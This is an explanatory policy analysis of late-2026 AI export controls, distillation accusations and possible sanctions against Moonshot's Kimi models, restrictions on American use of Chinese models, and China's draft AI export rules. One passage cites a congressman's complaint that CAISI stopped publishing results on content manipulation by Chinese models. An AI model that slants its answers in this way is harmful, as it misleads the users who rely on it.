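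### Licences for remote use of advanced chips

American export controls long focused on where chips were shipped, so Chinese companies rented them in other countries. The new rule is meant to stop this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing to certain companies. The requirement applies when the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

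"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip.

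That is plenty for serving a model to customers, but not enough for training one like K3. Suppose K3, with 104 billion active parameters, was trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.9 × 10^25 in all. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need about two years.

The rule also covers data centres that are linked and work as one, so a lab can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several buildings. K3.1 Pro shows how much a lab can gain from reinforcement learning, which may be easier to divide because a model's attempts at different tasks don't depend on each other. Separate sites could generate the attempts and send back the results. Whether such sites count as linked would depend on how Commerce interprets the rule.

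Data centres that were already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat matters mainly to operators that want to buy more American chips. Moonshot reportedly expects the loss of foreign chips to double the time between its major models, but it may not feel the full effect at once. If it keeps to its six-month schedule, its next major model is due around January, before the deadline.

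A second part of the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Commerce sees a risk that companies there will pass them on to China. American-owned buyers can be exempt. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

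The rule depends on sellers knowing who the final customer is, and a front company with hidden owners can be hard to recognise. It does nothing about chips already smuggled into China, or about Huawei's chips. The rule's effect also depends on how many licence applications officials approve.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) This is an odd thing for a department to say about its own rule, and it may mean that Commerce was less keen on the rule than the rest of the administration.

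Commerce also used the rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule had created an export-control category for the weights of certain AI models. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. The export rules now focus on chips and no longer have a category for model weights.

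Morrison Foerster warns that Commerce makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal. This could affect Moonshot, because Kratsios accused the company in July of building K3 on Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. If Moonshot rented the chips abroad, whether it broke the law may depend on how a court reads rules written before November.

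On 3 December lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and looking for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a convenient place to put measures that might not pass alone. A control written into law would also last longer than a Commerce rule, because repealing it would take another act of Congress. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration abandoned it.

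### Action against distillation, and sanctions

According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, Bessent said that Chinese firms send American models "hundreds of millions" of requests to "reconstruct their code" and compared the results to counterfeit goods. The comparison is misleading because distillation does not recover the original model's code or weights.

American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author, so a lab's clearest claim against a company that distills its model is usually breach of the terms of service. A lab can sue a known American customer for that, but a lawsuit is not much use against hundreds of anonymous accounts controlled from Beijing. This is one reason officials talk about sanctions, which don't require a court to rule on who owns the model's answers.

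Kratsios still has not made a convincing public case for sanctions. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. The timing also weakens his case, because the suspension of Fable 5 in June left Moonshot only about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers before launching K3. That may be enough time to improve the last stage of training, and Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models for longer, but copying Fable 5 can't explain most of K3.

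In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that labs in both countries use the technique widely. The second point complicates any rule against distillation. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs to start the post-training of its American model Inkling, and critics cited by Asia Times say Washington has threatened to punish this same practice. A workable rule would have to target deception, such as fake accounts or hidden locations, instead of the training method. Both the industry letter and Amodei call for targeted measures of roughly this kind.

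Diplomacy began before K3. A State Department cable told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar reported ahead of Trump's planned May meeting with Xi Jinping. For stronger action, Just Security, a site on national-security law, published a proposal to use several existing powers in stages:

- **The Entity List.** American companies need a licence to export controlled goods, software and technology to a company on this Commerce Department list.
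- **Financial sanctions.** Under emergency powers, the president can freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it.
- **Investment limits.** The Treasury keeps a list of Chinese companies, chosen for their military links, whose shares Americans may not buy.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials had considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List because of the risks from open models, and that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The effect would probably be smaller, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads Kimi is receiving something from it. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses.

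Financial sanctions would hurt Moonshot more, because Americans could no longer pay for its subscriptions or API. Sanctions would also outlaw the agreements that K3's licence requires large hosts to make, so companies like Amazon would probably have to drop the model. They may be harder to apply to people who use free copies of the weights, since those people pay Moonshot nothing. The emergency-powers law also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Users could argue that published weights qualify too.

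Investment limits could be awkward for Moonshot now because it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. They would raise the company's costs but would not affect the model itself.

As of early December, the United States seems not to have sanctioned Moonshot or added it to the Entity List, despite Bessent's threats. Amazon was still hosting K3 at the end of October, which it could hardly have done if Moonshot were under full financial sanctions.

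### Limits on American use of Chinese models

The government can most easily restrict its own purchases. A bipartisan group in Congress has proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Engineering Review. The Pentagon already lists Chinese companies that it links to China's military. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the list has 188 names and that the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with those companies after 30 June 2026. Alibaba, one of the companies on the list, is an investor in Moonshot. Such limits would keep Kimi out of government offices but would not affect the private companies that have been switching to it.

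Private companies have faced political pressure instead. Tolomia (2026) reported in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked DoorDash in the last week of July for documents about its use of Kimi K2.6. The two had opened an investigation into Chinese models, according to MeriTalk. Such a request does not prohibit a company from using a cheap model, but it adds legal costs and a risk of bad publicity.

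Bessent also suggested requiring companies to tell customers when they use a Chinese model. This would be less burdensome than a ban and would let customers decide. But it may be hard to define which models count as Chinese. Cursor built one of its products by training Kimi K2.5 further, so it would presumably have to disclose that. Inkling is a harder case, because Thinking Machines trained it in America but based its design largely on DeepSeek-V3.

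A full ban would be the most disruptive option and the hardest to enforce. Tom's Hardware notes that individuals could get around a website block with a VPN, which hides a user's location, although limits on apps and payments would still work. A company running the weights on its own servers sends no traffic to China to block, so officials would have to inspect its machines or rely on an employee to report it. A ban would stop large, law-abiding companies from using the model, but not the people most likely to misuse it.

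Obeying could raise companies' AI costs. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half even as its use of AI rose sharply. Jensen Huang, who sells the chips that these models run on, argued in July that Americans should embrace them and called them "excellent", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*.

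In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on content manipulation by Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Publishing them would help companies judge whether a model slants its answers, and it would not require a ban.

When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, no general ban was in force, and Americans could download them from Hugging Face.

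### American open models and looser rules

If American companies want cheap models they can run themselves, the government could help American labs supply them. The industry letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. These measures would mostly help smaller labs and universities, since Amazon and Nvidia can already afford to train large models.

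This approach would leave Moonshot free to compete. It would also take time, because in early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was still well behind K3.1 Pro. A lab that publishes its weights has trouble recovering the cost of training, so a single grant would not keep it near the frontier for long. But the approach would give customers an alternative to Kimi, which sanctions and bans can't do.

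Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a briefing in July that the president's plans required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor. At the same briefing, an unnamed official did not rule out further executive action on the risks of open models from China. By December, private companies had done far more than the government to produce new American open models.

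Sacks's proposal to loosen rules for American labs would mean easier permits for data centres, fewer state AI laws and no federal approval before release. Faster construction would help the labs, which are short of computing power. But a shortage of data centres is a poor explanation for why K3 isn't much further behind American models, because Moonshot built it with far fewer chips than its American competitors have.

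Pre-release approval could further reduce American labs' lead if reviews became long. The June limits were brief, but the voluntary review process that began on 2 July can take up to 30 days. The measured lag is about three months, so delaying every American model by a month would be a serious loss. A review of a few days would matter much less, and reviewers could find a dangerous flaw before the public did.

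In early December the administration was adding oversight of the leading labs. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, so they fall short of the mandatory tests Amodei wants, but they also depart from the "permissionless innovation" that Sacks credits with winning the internet for America.

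### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

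The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. The lighter treatment of open source fits Xi's call in July for more openness, but open-source releases would still need a license under the simplified process, and officials could delay them. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

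The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later, but Beijing could block the release of future models, especially if they are better at hacking. An American company planning to build on the next Kimi would have to consider whether Beijing will let Moonshot publish it and whether Washington will let Americans use it.
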